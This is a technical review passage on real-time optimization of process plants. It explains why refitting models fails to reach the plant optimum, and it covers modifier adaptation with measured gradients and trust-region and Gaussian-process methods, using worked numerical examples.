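Industry sources are more positive, but they mostly report payback times. Beautyman (2004) of the software vendor AspenTech, in *Assessing profitability of real-time optimization*, reports that many refinery applications pay for themselves very quickly and recommends audits before and after each project. An interviewee in Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants* mentions that the fastest documented paybacks took less than a month. A payback time compares a project's benefit with its cost, but it doesn't show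 whether the plant received the gain that the optimizer predicted. If the benefit was calculated with the optimizer's model, the payback time contains the same selection bias.

That practice is also common in research. Bastani (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, sampled 55 papers on data-driven decisions from *Management Science*. All but two used an estimated model to evaluate the policy they recommended. Bastani shows that such an evaluation can report large benefits that do not exist, even when the model is accurate and well calibrated, the historical data come from randomized treatment, and the analysts fit and evaluate on separate halves of the data.

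A shortfall can have causes other than model error. In the simulations in *ARRTOC* (2023), average profit fell below the predicted optimum by an amount that depended on the controllers beneath the optimizer. With one controller setting, a set point chosen for robustness earned 115% more than the nominal optimum. Someone auditing only the total shortfall could easily blame the model for a problem in the control loops.

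A better test would switch the optimizer on and off for randomly chosen periods and compare the plant's measured profit. If profit varied by 2% from day to day for unrelated reasons, engineers would need about 32 days in each state for a true gain of 1% to be twice its standard error. For a gain of 0.01%, the Brazilian system's median predicted gain for a single run, they would need about 320,000 days in each state.

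## Why does refitting the model not lead the optimizer to the plant's optimum?

Two-step RTO tries to correct model error by refitting the model to plant measurements in every cycle before it optimizes. Refitting can make the model's predictions match the plant at the current operating point. But the best set points depend on how profit and the limits change as the plant moves away from that point, and the model's slopes can stay wrong however good the fit is.

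### The two-step cycle

Once the plant has settled, data reconciliation adjusts the instrument readings so that they are consistent. Suppose one meter shows 100 tonnes an hour entering a vessel and two others show 61 and 42 leaving it, so measured outflow exceeds measured inflow by 3 tonnes an hour. If the meters are equally accurate, the smallest adjustment that makes the flows balance is one tonne an hour for each meter, which gives 101 in and 60 and 41 out.

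The software then fits the model. Write $y_p(u_k)$ for the plant's measured outputs at the current set points $u_k$, and $y(u_k, \theta)$ for the model's predictions with parameters $\theta$. The fit picks the parameters with the smallest weighted squared error $J$:

$$\theta_k = \arg\min_\theta J(\theta), \qquad J(\theta) = \sum_j w_j \left[\, y_{p,j}(u_k) - y_j(u_k, \theta) \,\right]^2.$$

With these parameters, the optimizer finds the set points $u^*_{k+1}$ that maximize predicted profit within the predicted limits. Many systems go only part of the way there. Marchetti (2009), in *Modifier-Adaptation Methodology for Real-Time Optimization*, gives the typical filter:

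$$u_{k+1} = u_k + K\,(u^*_{k+1} - u_k), \qquad 0 < K \le 1.$$

Naysmith and Douglas describe another safeguard from a hydrocracker project, where engineers capped each move at what the plant could absorb in one to three hours.

In crude oil distillation, according to Câmara and colleagues, the minimum interval between optimizer runs is typically 30 minutes to 2 hours. Both commercial systems they examined reduce each instrument's readings from a recent window, commonly an hour long, to a single average. The fit therefore uses data from one operating point, which contains no information about slopes, so the slopes of the refitted model come from its equations.

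### A perfect fit at the wrong operating point

Suppose a plant adds a reagent at a rate $u$ and makes product worth $y$. The reagent costs $u^2$, so profit is $y - u^2$. In the plant, the yield levels off as more reagent goes in:

$$y_p = 4u - u^2.$$

The plant's profit is then $4u - 2u^2$, which peaks at $u = 1$ with a value of 2. In the model, product is proportional to reagent, $y = \theta u$, and the software refits $\theta$ each cycle.

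The fit gives $\theta = y_p/u = 4 - u$. The optimizer maximizes $\theta u - u^2$, which peaks at $u = \theta/2$. Together, the two steps give

$$u_{\text{next}} = 2 - \tfrac{u}{2}.$$

The table follows a plant that happens to start at its true optimum.

| Cycle | $u$ | Refitted $\theta$ | Next $u$ | Plant's profit at $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
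| 3 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 1.375 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.375 | 2.625 | 1.3125 | 1.719 |
| At rest | 4/3 | 8/3 | 4/3 | 16/9, or 1.778 |

The model fits the measured yield exactly in every row, but the cycle moves the plant away from its optimum and settles at $u = 4/3$, where profit is 11% lower.

Refitting corrects the model's average yield but not its marginal yield, which is the extra product from one more unit of reagent. At $u = 4/3$ the plant makes 8/3 units of product per unit of reagent on average, but its marginal yield is only $4 - 2u = 4/3$. The model is a straight line through the origin, so its average and marginal yields are equal, and fitting the average to 8/3 sets the marginal yield to 8/3 as well. The marginal cost of reagent is also $2u = 8/3$, so the optimizer stays at $u = 4/3$, even though the last unit of reagent in the plant costs twice what its product is worth.

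At the resting point, the model predicts a profit of 16/9 and the plant earns that amount, which is 2/9 less than it would earn at its optimum. The optimizer's curse makes actual profit fall short of predicted profit, but there is no such shortfall here, so an audit that compared the two would not detect the loss.

Comparing the plant's data from successive cycles would have revealed the error. Between the second and third cycles, $u$ fell by 0.25 and the yield fell by 0.3125, a slope of 1.25, while the refitted model had slopes of 2.5 and 2.75. Gradient-correction methods use such differences, but refitting to the latest averages discards them. Câmara and colleagues note that commercial software usually doesn't fit several data sets together.

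### Model adequacy

Forbes, Marlin and MacGregor (1994), in *Model adequacy requirements for optimizing plant operations*, developed checks for whether a model-based optimizer can have its optimum where the real process has it. A model is adequate if the RTO scheme that uses it can come to rest at the plant's true optimum $u_p^*$. Marchetti lists conditions that are sufficient for two-step RTO. Written for profit rather than cost, they require some set of parameter values $\bar\theta$ for which

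$$g_i(u_p^*, \bar\theta) = 0 \;\text{ for limits active in the plant}, \qquad g_i(u_p^*, \bar\theta) < 0 \;\text{ for the others},$$

$$\nabla_r \Phi(u_p^*, \bar\theta) = 0, \qquad \nabla_r^2 \Phi(u_p^*, \bar\theta) \prec 0,$$

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}(\bar\theta) = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial \theta^2}(\bar\theta) \succ 0.$$

The first line requires the model to have the same active limits as the plant. The subscript $r$ in the second line restricts the derivatives to directions that keep the active limits active. In those directions, predicted profit must be flat (the first-order condition) and curve downwards (the second-order condition). The curvature term includes the curvature of the active limits, and shadow prices must be non-negative, as in the KKT conditions. The third line requires $\bar\theta$ to be the values that the fit gives when the plant runs at its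 optimum.

The straight-line model fails at the step from the second line to the third. Its optimum is at $u = 1$ only if $\theta = 2$. But the plant's yield there is 3, so fitting the model to that yield gives $\theta = 3$.

Most models with structural errors fail in a similar way because there are more conditions to satisfy than parameters to adjust. The fitting equations alone determine all the parameters, as Marchetti points out, so none can be adjusted to meet the optimality conditions. Bonvin (2012), in *Model Adequacy for Real-Time Optimization*, likewise argues that two-step RTO in general has too few degrees of freedom to reach the plant's optimum. Bonvin suggests a possible remedy, which is to fit the model to estimates of the plant's optimality conditions as well as to its outputs.

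A model with the right structure passes, since the true parameter values satisfy every condition, but a model with the wrong structure can also pass by luck. For the same plant, the model $y = \theta + 2u$ has a slope of 2, which happens to be the plant's slope at its optimum, $u = 1$. Refitting $\theta$ only shifts the line up or down, so the optimizer picks $u = 1$ in every cycle. At $u = 4/3$, this model and the straight line through the origin both fit the measured yield exactly, but the first moves the plant to its optimum while the second keeps it where it is. The quality of the fit is therefore not a basis for choosing between them.

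Engineers can rarely check a model's adequacy directly, because the conditions for adequacy refer to the plant's optimum, which nobody knows. Marchetti and colleagues call these conditions difficult both to achieve and to verify. Engineers can instead test a simplified model against a detailed one that stands in for the plant.

### The Williams-Otto reactor

The standard test of this kind uses a simulated stirred tank from the Williams-Otto plant, a textbook chemical process. Two reactants, A and B, flow into the tank. P and E are the valuable products, G is waste, and C is an intermediate that reacts further. Forbes and colleagues used this tank to test two simplified sets of reactions for adequacy.

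| Real reactions | Reactions in the model |
|---|---|
| A + B → C | A + 2B → P + E |
| B + C → P + E | A + B + P → G |
| C + P → G | |

The model leaves out C, which makes up only 1.5% of the reactor's contents at the optimum. Marchetti ran two-step RTO on this reactor without measurement noise. The flow of A was fixed, and the optimizer chose the flow of B and the temperature. In each cycle the software refitted the rate constants of the two model reactions to the measured fractions of A, B, E, G and P.

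From three different starting points, the cycle came to rest at the same place:

| | Flow of B (kg/s) | Temperature (°C) | Profit ($/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant's optimum | 4.787 | 89.7 | 190.98 |
| Where two-step RTO stops | 4.805 | 84.0 | about 181 |

The profit in the last row comes from solving Marchetti's plant equations at that point, and it is about 5% below the optimum. The flow of B is almost right, and nearly all the loss comes from a temperature 5.7 degrees too low. One of the three runs began at the plant's optimum, so here too the cycle moved the plant away from its best operating point.

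The model fit the measurements at the resting point very well, with a typical error of 0.4 percentage points in the five mass fractions (the squared errors summed to $9 \times 10^{-5}$). Marchetti also searched for rate constants that put the model's optimum where the plant's is, and found two sets. Both fit the measurements worse, so refitting never yields them.

Refitting may still be much better than leaving the model alone. In *Steady-State Real-Time Optimization* (Pannocchia, 2021), applying the model's optimum without refitting lost 22% of the achievable profit in a slightly different version of the same reactor. The two versions use different units and prices, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

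### Cycling

Both examples converged, but convergence is not guaranteed. Chachuat, Srinivasan and Bonvin write in *Model Parameterization Tailored to Real-time Optimization* (2008) that when the model does not match the plant, it is "anybody's guess" whether the scheme converges and to which point.

Whether it converges depends on how a small deviation in the set points grows or shrinks over one cycle. A deviation changes the measurements, which changes the fitted parameters, which changes the next set points. In the reagent example the combined factor is $-\tfrac12$, so the distance from the resting point halves each time and switches sides. If the plant's yield levels off twice as sharply, $y_p = 4u - 2u^2$, the same model gives

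$$u_{\text{next}} = 2 - u,$$

and the factor is $-1$. A plant that starts at $u = 0.5$ goes to 1.5, back to 0.5, and so on for ever. Its profit alternates between 1.25 and −0.75, with a perfect fit each time. With a still sharper curve, the swings would grow until the plant hit some limit.

The filter can stop the cycling. With $K = \tfrac12$ the plant goes straight to $u = 1$ and stays there, earning 1, but it would earn 4/3 at the optimum, $u = 2/3$. The filter affects whether and how fast the plant reaches the resting point, but not where that point is. Forbes (1994), in *Model Structure and Adjustable Parameter Selection for Operations Optimization*, therefore treats stability as a separate requirement from adequacy.

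### Parameters that the data cannot determine

Adding parameters to the model seems a natural way to get the slopes right. The model $y = \theta_1 u - \theta_2 u^2$ has the plant's structure, but a single operating point provides one equation for two unknowns. At $u = 4/3$, all of these pairs fit exactly:

| $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Optimal $u$ according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 8/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
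| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 16/3 | 2 | 8/9 |

Only the middle row describes the plant. Which row the software returns depends on details such as the solver's starting guess. Engineers call such parameters unidentifiable and usually fix some of them in advance. The model of the Williams-Otto reactor has four rate parameters that the measurements can't determine together, so Marchetti refitted only two. But fixing a parameter at a wrong value brings back the structural error. With $\theta_2 = 0$, the model is again the straight line that led the optimizer to settle at 4/3.

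Chachuat and colleagues describe a trade-off in how many parameters to refit. Refitting fewer requires less variation in the data and gives more reliable estimates, but refitting too few can lead to a completely wrong model and a false optimum. They advise refitting parameters that the data can determine, that represent real changes in the process, and that help the plant approach its optimum.

In the two Brazilian refineries that Câmara and colleagues studied, engineers chose the parameters from experience rather than by a systematic method. One system described the crude oil by 11 parameters and confined each to a plausible range. In many runs, some parameters ended up at the edge of their range. Câmara and colleagues warn that this hides the problem, because the fit then shifts the remaining error into other estimates. They also found that engineers had given unmeasured parameters arbitrary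 target values and treated those values as measurements in the fit, which biases the estimates towards them.

### Data from a plant that has not settled

The fit compares a steady-state model with plant data, so data taken during a transition gives wrong parameters. When the feed rate in the reagent example drops from 1.5 to 1.25, the fit should give $\theta = 2.75$. If the software takes its data halfway through the response, it gets 2.875 and picks 1.44 as the next feed rate instead of 1.38.

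Detecting steady state is difficult because measurements never stop fluctuating. Câmara and colleagues applied two versions of the same statistical test to 23 days of flow and temperature readings from one refinery. The original version almost never classified the signals as steady. The version in the commercial software, which includes a tolerance set by the user, classified them as steady nearly all the time. In one stretch of data, the software detected changes late and passed readings to the steady-state model while the plant was still changing.

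A strict test leaves the optimizer idle for long periods, and a lenient one lets bad data through. Choosing between them requires knowing which leads to higher profit.

Instrument errors have a similar effect. A flow meter that reads 2% high changes the fitted parameters, and the optimizer responds to a change that never happened in the plant. Patrón and Ricardez-Sandoval note in *Bootstrapped gross error detection for efficient and fault-tolerant real-time optimization* that statistical methods that give less weight to outliers reduce this effect, but don't remove it completely or locate the faulty instrument.

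### Noise and design cost

Random measurement noise also makes the parameters jump between cycles, as those for the crude oil did at the Brazilian refinery, and the set points jump with them.

Forbes and Marlin (1996), in *Design cost*, put this loss and the loss from an inadequate model on one scale. They define the design cost of an RTO system as the profit lost through offset, meaning the distance between the average set point and the true optimum, and through the variance of the set points. Because the loss near a smooth interior optimum grows with the square of the error, a set point with offset $b$ and standard deviation $s$ loses on average, for a profit curvature of $k$,

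$$\tfrac12\, k\,(b^2 + s^2).$$

In the reagent example $k$ is 4, and the offset of 1/3 causes a loss of 2/9, or 0.22. If a more elaborate scheme removes the offset but reacts so strongly to noise that its set points have a standard deviation of 0.4, it loses 0.32 on average. The simple scheme with the wrong model is then better unless its own set points have a standard deviation above about 0.22.

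This is the best argument for two-step RTO even where the model's structure is wrong. Chachuat and colleagues report that the standard two-step method sometimes does better than methods that compensate for mismatch when design cost is extended to count the speed of convergence. The comparison depends on the noise level. Averaging over longer periods reduces the variance of any scheme but not its offset, so the two-step method's advantage shrinks when the plant stays undisturbed long enough to average.

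### Where two-step RTO works

If the mismatch is purely parametric and the data determine the parameters, two-step RTO can find the plant's optimum in a single cycle. Suppose the model of the reagent plant is $y = \theta u - u^2$. The fit gives $\theta = 4$ at any feed rate, and the optimizer moves directly to $u = 1$. If a fresh catalyst raises the plant's coefficient from 4 to 5, the next fit gives $\theta = 5$ and the optimizer moves to the new optimum of 1.25. Many week-to-week changes in a plant are of this kind, including fouling, catalyst decay and changes in feed quality. Bonvin, François and Bunin (2013), in *Real-Time Optimization of Chemical Processes*, describe two-step RTO as current industrial practice for following an optimum that moves with such disturbances.

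Marchetti writes that good results require little structural mismatch and enough variation in the operating conditions to estimate the parameters, and that plants rarely meet these conditions. This may be too pessimistic for plants that run at their limits. If the reagent pump can deliver at most 0.8, the straight-line model and the plant both have their optimum at 0.8, so the wrong slope does no harm. With several set points, each active limit that the plant can measure and hold removes one direction in which a wrong slope matters. A predicted limit does not give this protection, because if the refitted model misplaces the limit, two-step RTO can settle at a point that violates it.

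There is little evidence from running plants. Pannocchia describes RTO above MPC as the standard approach for plants that operate around a steady state, but that does not show how close those plants come to their optimum. The Brazilian audit remains the most detailed public assessment. Câmara and colleagues suggest several reasons why the fit so often failed to converge there: a very large nonlinear model, parameters that are held fixed but in reality change, and the solver and its settings.

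Câmara and colleagues also question whether wrong model structure is the main problem in practice. Faulty steady-state detection, unmeasured changes in the feed and wrong values for fixed parameters can each spoil the result. Bad steady-state data would also harm methods that measure the plant's gradients. They write that such methods are nearly absent from industry because the experiments take a long time and reduce production.

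## Can plant measurements correct the optimizer's gradients?

The model's equations still determine its gradients after refitting, so a two-step optimizer can settle at the wrong point even when the model fits the measurements perfectly. The alternative is to measure the plant's gradients and add the difference between them and the model's gradients to the optimization problem. If this method converges, it reaches a point where the plant satisfies the KKT conditions, even if the model's equations are wrong. But measuring the gradients requires experiments on a running plant.

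In their 2016 review, Marchetti and colleagues trace gradient correction to Roberts, who added it to the two-step cycle in 1979. Roberts kept the refitting step because the correction was valid only if the model's outputs matched the plant's. Tatjewski later pointed out that adding a constant to each predicted output gives the same match without refitting. Gao and Engell then corrected the limits as well as the profit, and in 2009 Marchetti and two colleagues gave the method its present form and name, modifier adaptation.

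### One cycle of modifier adaptation

The model's parameters stay fixed. Once the plant has settled at the set points $u_k$, the software calculates how far the model is off there, in value and in slope:

$$\varepsilon_{i,k} = g_{p,i}(u_k) - g_i(u_k), \qquad \lambda_{i,k} = \nabla g_{p,i}(u_k) - \nabla g_i(u_k), \qquad \lambda^{\Phi}_k = \nabla\Phi_p(u_k) - \nabla\Phi(u_k).$$

These differences are the modifiers. The optimizer adds them to the model's functions and solves

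$$\max_u \; \Phi(u) + (\lambda^{\Phi}_k)^{T}(u-u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(u) + \varepsilon_{i,k} + \lambda_{i,k}^{T}(u-u_k) \le 0.$$

Profit needs no value correction, because adding a constant to it does not change which point is best. A limit on an input needs no modifiers.

In the cooling example, the model puts the heat release at 0.75 megawatt-hours per tonne instead of 0.8. At the resulting feed rate of 80 tonnes an hour, the plant is 4 megawatts over its 60-megawatt limit. The value correction is therefore 4 and the slope correction is 0.05. The corrected limit is

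$$0.75u - 60 + 4 + 0.05\,(u-80) = 0.8u - 60 \le 0,$$

which is the plant's true limit, and the next feed rate is 75. One cycle is enough here because both limits are straight lines.

### Correcting values only

Constraint adaptation uses the value corrections $\varepsilon$ but not the slope corrections, so it needs no extra experiments. In the cooling example, the corrected limit is then $0.75u - 56 \le 0$. The feed rate goes from 80 to 74.67, then to 75.02, and converges to 75. When the scheme converges, the corrected limits have the same values as the plant's, so the plant satisfies all of them.

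The resting point is also the most profitable one if the plant's optimum is a corner, with as many independent active limits as inputs, and the model picks the right corner. *Modifier Adaptation as a Feedback Control Scheme* (Marchetti, de Avila Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) gives the condition for this, which amounts to calculating the shadow prices at the plant's optimum from the model's slopes and checking that none is negative. For the two-product plant with estimated margins of 2.5 and 2.4, they are 2.4 for the column and 0.1 for the furnace, so the model meets the condition. With margins of 2.4 and 2.5, the furnace's shadow price is −0.1. The optimizer then goes to the wrong corner, and value corrections can't move it to the right one.

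Marchetti and colleagues tested constraint adaptation on BlueGEN, a commercial fuel-cell unit that makes up to 1.5 kilowatts of electricity from natural gas. Every five minutes, the optimizer used a simplified model to choose the current and the flows of fuel, air and cooling air. At an output of 1 kilowatt, electrical efficiency rose from about 55% to 64.5% in half an hour and settled at 64%. The optimizer also found the best operating points at 1.25 and 1.5 kilowatts, which lay on different sets of limits. The size of the efficiency gain depends partly on how well the unit was running beforehand.

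Constraint adaptation suits the fuel cell because four conditions determine its four inputs. But the reagent plant from the discussion of refitting has no active limit. With the fixed model $y = 3u$, constraint adaptation sets the feed rate to 1.5 in every cycle. The plant then earns 1.5, although it could earn 2 at a feed rate of 1, and only a slope correction can recover the difference.

### Why a resting point satisfies the plant's KKT conditions

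At $u = u_k$ the terms in $(u-u_k)$ vanish. The corrected limits therefore have the plant's measured values there, and the corrected slopes are the plant's slopes:

$$g_i + \varepsilon_{i,k} = g_{p,i}, \qquad \nabla g_i + \lambda_{i,k} = \nabla g_{p,i}, \qquad \nabla\Phi + \lambda^{\Phi}_k = \nabla\Phi_p.$$

Suppose the scheme comes to rest at $u_\infty$, so that the optimizer, with corrections measured at $u_\infty$, picks $u_\infty$ again. That point must satisfy the KKT conditions of the corrected problem. Replacing each corrected quantity in them with the plant quantity it equals gives

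$$\nabla\Phi_p(u_\infty) = \sum_i \mu_i \nabla g_{p,i}(u_\infty), \qquad \mu_i \ge 0, \qquad \mu_i\, g_{p,i}(u_\infty) = 0, \qquad g_{p,i}(u_\infty) \le 0.$$

These are the plant's KKT conditions. They no longer contain the model, and the $\mu_i$ are the plant's shadow prices. Faulwasser and Bonvin give the same argument in a few lines in *On the Use of Second-Order Modifiers for Real-Time Optimization*. It requires exact slopes and active limits with linearly independent gradients. François, Costello and colleagues (2016) point out in *Extension of Modifier Adaptation for Controlled Plants using Static Open-Loop Models* that, with noisy measurements, the plant only gets close to a KKT point.

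The 2016 review reports that all six variants of modifier adaptation tried on the simulated Williams-Otto reactor reached the plant's optimum, which two-step RTO missed. The variants differed mainly in how many cycles they took.

### Does the scheme come to rest?

The proof says nothing about whether the plant ever reaches a resting point. In the reagent example, the model's profit is $3u - u^2$ and the plant's is $4u - 2u^2$. The slope correction at $u_k$ is $(4-4u_k)-(3-2u_k) = 1-2u_k$, so the optimizer maximizes $3u - u^2 + (1-2u_k)\,u$ and picks

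$$u_{\text{next}} = 2 - u_k.$$

A plant that starts at its optimum, $u = 1$, now stays there, which it did not do with refitting. From any other start it oscillates forever. For example, a plant that starts at $u = 0.5$ alternates between $u = 0.5$ and $u = 1.5$, and it earns 1.5 at both points.

The reason is easier to see if the update has the form of a feedback controller, as Marchetti and colleagues propose:

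$$u_{\text{next}} = u_k + \frac{4-4u_k}{2}.$$

The numerator is the plant's measured slope, and the denominator is the curvature of the model's profit, the only part of the model that still affects the step. The plant's profit curves twice as sharply as the model's, so each step is twice as long as it should be and ends equally far from the optimum on the other side. A filter of $K = \tfrac12$ halves the step, so the plant reaches $u = 1$ in one move from any starting point.

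With one input and quadratic profits, the distance to the optimum changes in each cycle by the factor

$$1 - K\,\frac{k_p}{k},$$

where $k_p$ is the plant's curvature and $k$ the model's. Marchetti's thesis has an example in which the plant curves four times as sharply as the model. Without a filter, the distance triples every cycle until the plant hits a bound, and the scheme converges only if $K$ is below one half. A model that curves too sharply is less troublesome, because it makes the steps short and the approach slow. For several inputs, Faulwasser and Bonvin show that a filter strictly between 0 and 1 is enough if

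$$\lVert I - H^{-1}H_p \rVert \le 1,$$

where $H$ and $H_p$ are the matrices of second derivatives of the model and the plant.

Engineers don't know $H_p$, so they can't check this. François and colleagues conclude that the only practical option is to tune the filter by simulation or trial. In *Adaptive Tuning of Online Feedback Optimization for Process Control Applications*, Zagorowska, Ortmann and colleagues (2026) automate the tuning for a related kind of controller, which takes repeated gradient steps based on measurements. The operator sets only how much the inputs and the objective may change per iteration. This worked better than standard manual tuning in simulations of a reactor and of gas lift, in which injected gas helps oil rise in a well.

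The proof also doesn't cover the operating points the plant passes through before convergence. In the cooling example with value corrections only, the second feed rate is safely inside the limit and the third is slightly over it. Marchetti warns that modifier adaptation can also violate limits after starting from a safe point. A smaller filter reduces the violation but slows convergence. A large modifier can leave the corrected problem without a solution.

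### The model still needs the right curvature

Even with exact gradients, the optimizer stays at the plant's optimum only if the corrected model also has an optimum there. The modifiers make the first-order conditions hold, but they don't change the model's curvature.

The 2016 review illustrates this with a plant whose cost is $u_1^2 + u_2^2$, which is lowest at the origin. It compares two models of that cost:

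$$u_1^2 + u_2^4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_1^2 - u_2^4.$$

Both models have zero slope at the origin and the same second derivatives there, 2 and 0. The first has its minimum at the origin, so the scheme can stay there. The second decreases in both directions along $u_2$, so the optimizer immediately leaves the plant's best point. The example is borderline because one second derivative is zero. A model is adequate if it clearly curves upward in every direction that the active limits leave free, and inadequate if it curves downward in any of them.

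This requirement is much weaker than the adequacy conditions for two-step RTO. A modeller can meet it without knowing the plant's optimum by using a strictly convex cost (which means a strictly concave profit) and convex limits. François and colleagues see little harm in replacing the original model with such an approximation, since the modifiers correct its values and slopes anyway. However, Matias and Jäschke (2020), in *Online Model Maintenance in Real-time Optimization Methods*, note that local quadratic approximations are always adequate but converge more slowly because their curvature is inaccurate.

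*A Multiple Solution Approach to Real-Time Optimization* (2022) applies the same measured corrections to several models. The optimizer solves each model separately, and the plant then moves to a point based on the solutions, such as the average of the convex models' solutions or the solution nearest the current operating point. This takes more computing than the standard method but no more experiments, and it performed better in three simulated cases.

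Faulwasser and Bonvin correct the curvature too. In the reagent example, this would take the plant to its optimum in one step without a filter. But fitting a full quadratic requires $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ operating points for $n$ inputs, which is 6 for two inputs and 66 for ten. The 2016 review calls estimating second derivatives from a few noisy measurements an unsolved problem.

### Measuring the plant's slopes

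The simplest way to measure a slope is to nudge one input, wait for the plant to settle, and divide the change in profit by the size of the nudge. The same nudge gives the slopes of all the measured limits. Each input needs its own nudge, so a plant that takes five hours to settle would need 15 hours per cycle with two inputs and 55 hours with ten. The feed may well change in that time.

Marchetti compared both methods on a laboratory rig with three connected water tanks. The optimizer set the voltages of two pumps to minimize pumping effort while keeping every level above 5 centimetres. Constraint adaptation ran in 30-minute cycles, held the middle tank at its limit, and recovered within a few cycles after someone partly closed a valve. Adding slope corrections, with a test change of −0.5 volts to each pump, lengthened the cycle to 90 minutes. The rig settled at a point that needed slightly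 less pumping effort, but every test change took the middle tank's level slightly below its limit. Raising the voltages instead would have avoided this, but the extra pumping effort would have exceeded what the corrections saved. Marchetti recommends updating the slopes less often in such cases.

Noise restricts how small a nudge can be. For one input, suppose the measured profit stays within a band of width $\delta$ and the curvature of profit is at most $k$. A nudge of size $h$ then gives a slope error of at most

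$$\frac{k h}{2} + \frac{\delta}{h}.$$

The first term comes from the curvature between the two points and the second from the noise. The bound is smallest at $h = \sqrt{2\delta/k}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\delta k}$. In the reagent plant $k$ is 4. If the noise band is 0.02, or 1% of the best profit, the best nudge is 0.1 and the slope estimate can still be wrong by 0.4. If that error persisted, the plant would settle 0.1 away from its optimum and lose 0.02 in profit, equal to the width of the noise band. With a nudge of 0.01, the bound rises above 2, the plant's true slope at $u = 0.5$.

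An isolated error does less damage. In a gas-lift simulation, *Sensitivity of Online Feedback Optimization to time-varying parameters* (2025) found that a slope error at a single step hardly mattered after many iterations. Poor initial estimates are therefore acceptable if they improve as the plant runs.

The optimizer can estimate slopes from past operating points without extra experiments. In the refitted reagent example, two successive points gave a slope of 1.25. The true marginal yield at the second point is 1.5, so the estimate is rough but much better than the refitted model's. Near the optimum, successive points are so close together that noise exceeds the differences between their measurements. Dual modifier adaptation therefore requires each new operating point to be far enough from the earlier ones, in enough directions, to keep the error bound below a chosen value. As a result,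 the plant must keep moving slightly even when moving no longer improves its performance.

Other methods use the plant's transient response instead of waiting for the plant to settle. Extremum-seeking control adds a small wave to each input and estimates the slopes from how the outputs respond. The wave has to be slow compared with the plant, and the 2016 review warns that convergence can be prohibitively slow with several inputs. *On Persistently Resetting Learning Integrators* (2025) proposes integrators that reset in time with the exploratory signal and estimate slopes from measurements of cost alone. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) also cautions that model-free estimates can be slow, and suggests using the model's gradient from moment to moment while slowly correcting it with measured gradients.

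Measured slopes can also help distinguish between models that fit the outputs equally well, like the two refitted reagent models. Matias and Jäschke compare measured slopes and outputs with each candidate model's predictions to choose a model structure while the plant runs. In simulations of a reactor and a network of oil wells, their method picked the right structure and reached the plant's optimum.

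### Measuring only the slopes that matter

Directional modifier adaptation measures the plant's gradients along only a few combinations of inputs and takes the rest from the model. Engineers choose these combinations by varying the model's uncertain parameters and finding the directions in which the optimality conditions change most. The plant then settles at a point where no move along the measured directions would raise profit, which may not be its true optimum.

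Marchetti and colleagues describe a test on a 2.5-square-metre kite flying figures of eight on a 35-metre line. The aim was to maximize the tension in the line, a measure of how much energy the kite could harvest. A sensitivity analysis had reduced the description of the flight path to two parameters, height and curvature. Because the wind varied so much, each measurement was an average over seven loops. Average tension rose from about 80 to about 135 kilograms-force during the 17 minutes the optimizer ran. The kite flew a fixed path before and after, with a tension of about 80 kilograms-force in both periods, so a lasting change in the wind is unlikely to explain the rise. However, that fixed path was rather high and narrow, which left plenty of room for improvement.

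Most applications in the 2016 review had fewer than five inputs. Five of the applications were experiments. Four were at laboratory scale, and one was in industry, on a leaching process with four tanks in series.

### Comparing predicted and realized improvement

The corrected model is accurate only near the current operating point, so a long step is risky. A filter shortens every step by the same fraction. A trust-region method keeps the next point within a set radius of the current one and adjusts that radius according to how accurate the last prediction was. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes schemes that combine trust regions with Gaussian-process corrections, a statistical alternative to the linear modifiers.

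In the version that the 2016 review presents, the plant tries the proposed point $u^*_{k+1}$, and the software calculates the ratio of realized to predicted improvement:

$$\omega_k = \frac{\Phi_p(u^*_{k+1}) - \Phi_p(u_k)}{\Phi_{m,k}(u^*_{k+1}) - \Phi_{m,k}(u_k)}.$$

Here $\Phi_{m,k}$ is the corrected profit function. If the ratio is high enough, the plant stays at the new point and the radius can grow. If it is too low, the plant returns to the previous point and the radius shrinks.

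Suppose the reagent plant starts at $u = 0.5$ with a radius of 1. The optimizer proposes 1.5 and predicts a gain of 1, but the plant gains nothing. The ratio of actual to predicted gain is zero, so the plant returns to 0.5 and the radius drops to, say, 0.5. The optimizer now proposes $u = 1$ and predicts a gain of 0.75. The plant gains 0.5, so the ratio is two thirds. The plant is now at its optimum, and no one had to tune a filter.

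This procedure provably drives the plant's slope to zero for problems without limits, under conditions that are hard to check in practice. The predicted gains must be large enough to distinguish from noise. With gains like the Brazilian refinery's median of 0.01%, the ratio would be nearly meaningless. Each rejected proposal also takes production time, although its measurements can still help estimate the slopes. Because the ratio compares only profit, a step can pass the test while the plant violates a limit.

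## Can a plant be tuned by experiment without crossing its limits?

A trust region keeps each step short, but a limit violation is still discovered only after the plant has moved to the new point. To rule out a bad point beforehand, the optimizer needs an estimate of how wrong its prediction could be there. Safe Bayesian optimization gets that estimate from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a standard deviation for every prediction. The method's mathematical guarantee of safety depends on numbers that engineers usually have to guess.

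### Predictions with a standard deviation

Suppose a reactor's product has an impurity limit. Let $h(u)$ be how far the impurity is below that limit at feed rate $u$, in tenths of a percentage point. The plant meets the limit if $h(u) \ge 0$. The laboratory measures $h = 2$ at 60 tonnes an hour, and the engineers want to predict $h$ at other feed rates.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar feed rates give similar results. Engineers choose a kernel, which is a function that gives the correlation $\rho$ between the values at two points. A common choice is

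$$\rho = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-u')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the length scale $\ell$ determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Suppose that before any measurement, every value has mean zero and a standard deviation of one. After one exact measurement $y$ at $u'$, the prediction at $u$ has mean and standard deviation

$$\mu(u) = \rho\, y, \qquad \sigma(u) = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

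(In this section, $\mu$ is a mean and not a shadow price.) With a length scale of 10 tonnes an hour, the single measurement gives these predictions:

| Feed rate (t/h) | Predicted room $\mu$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | $\mu - 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 65 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 70 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
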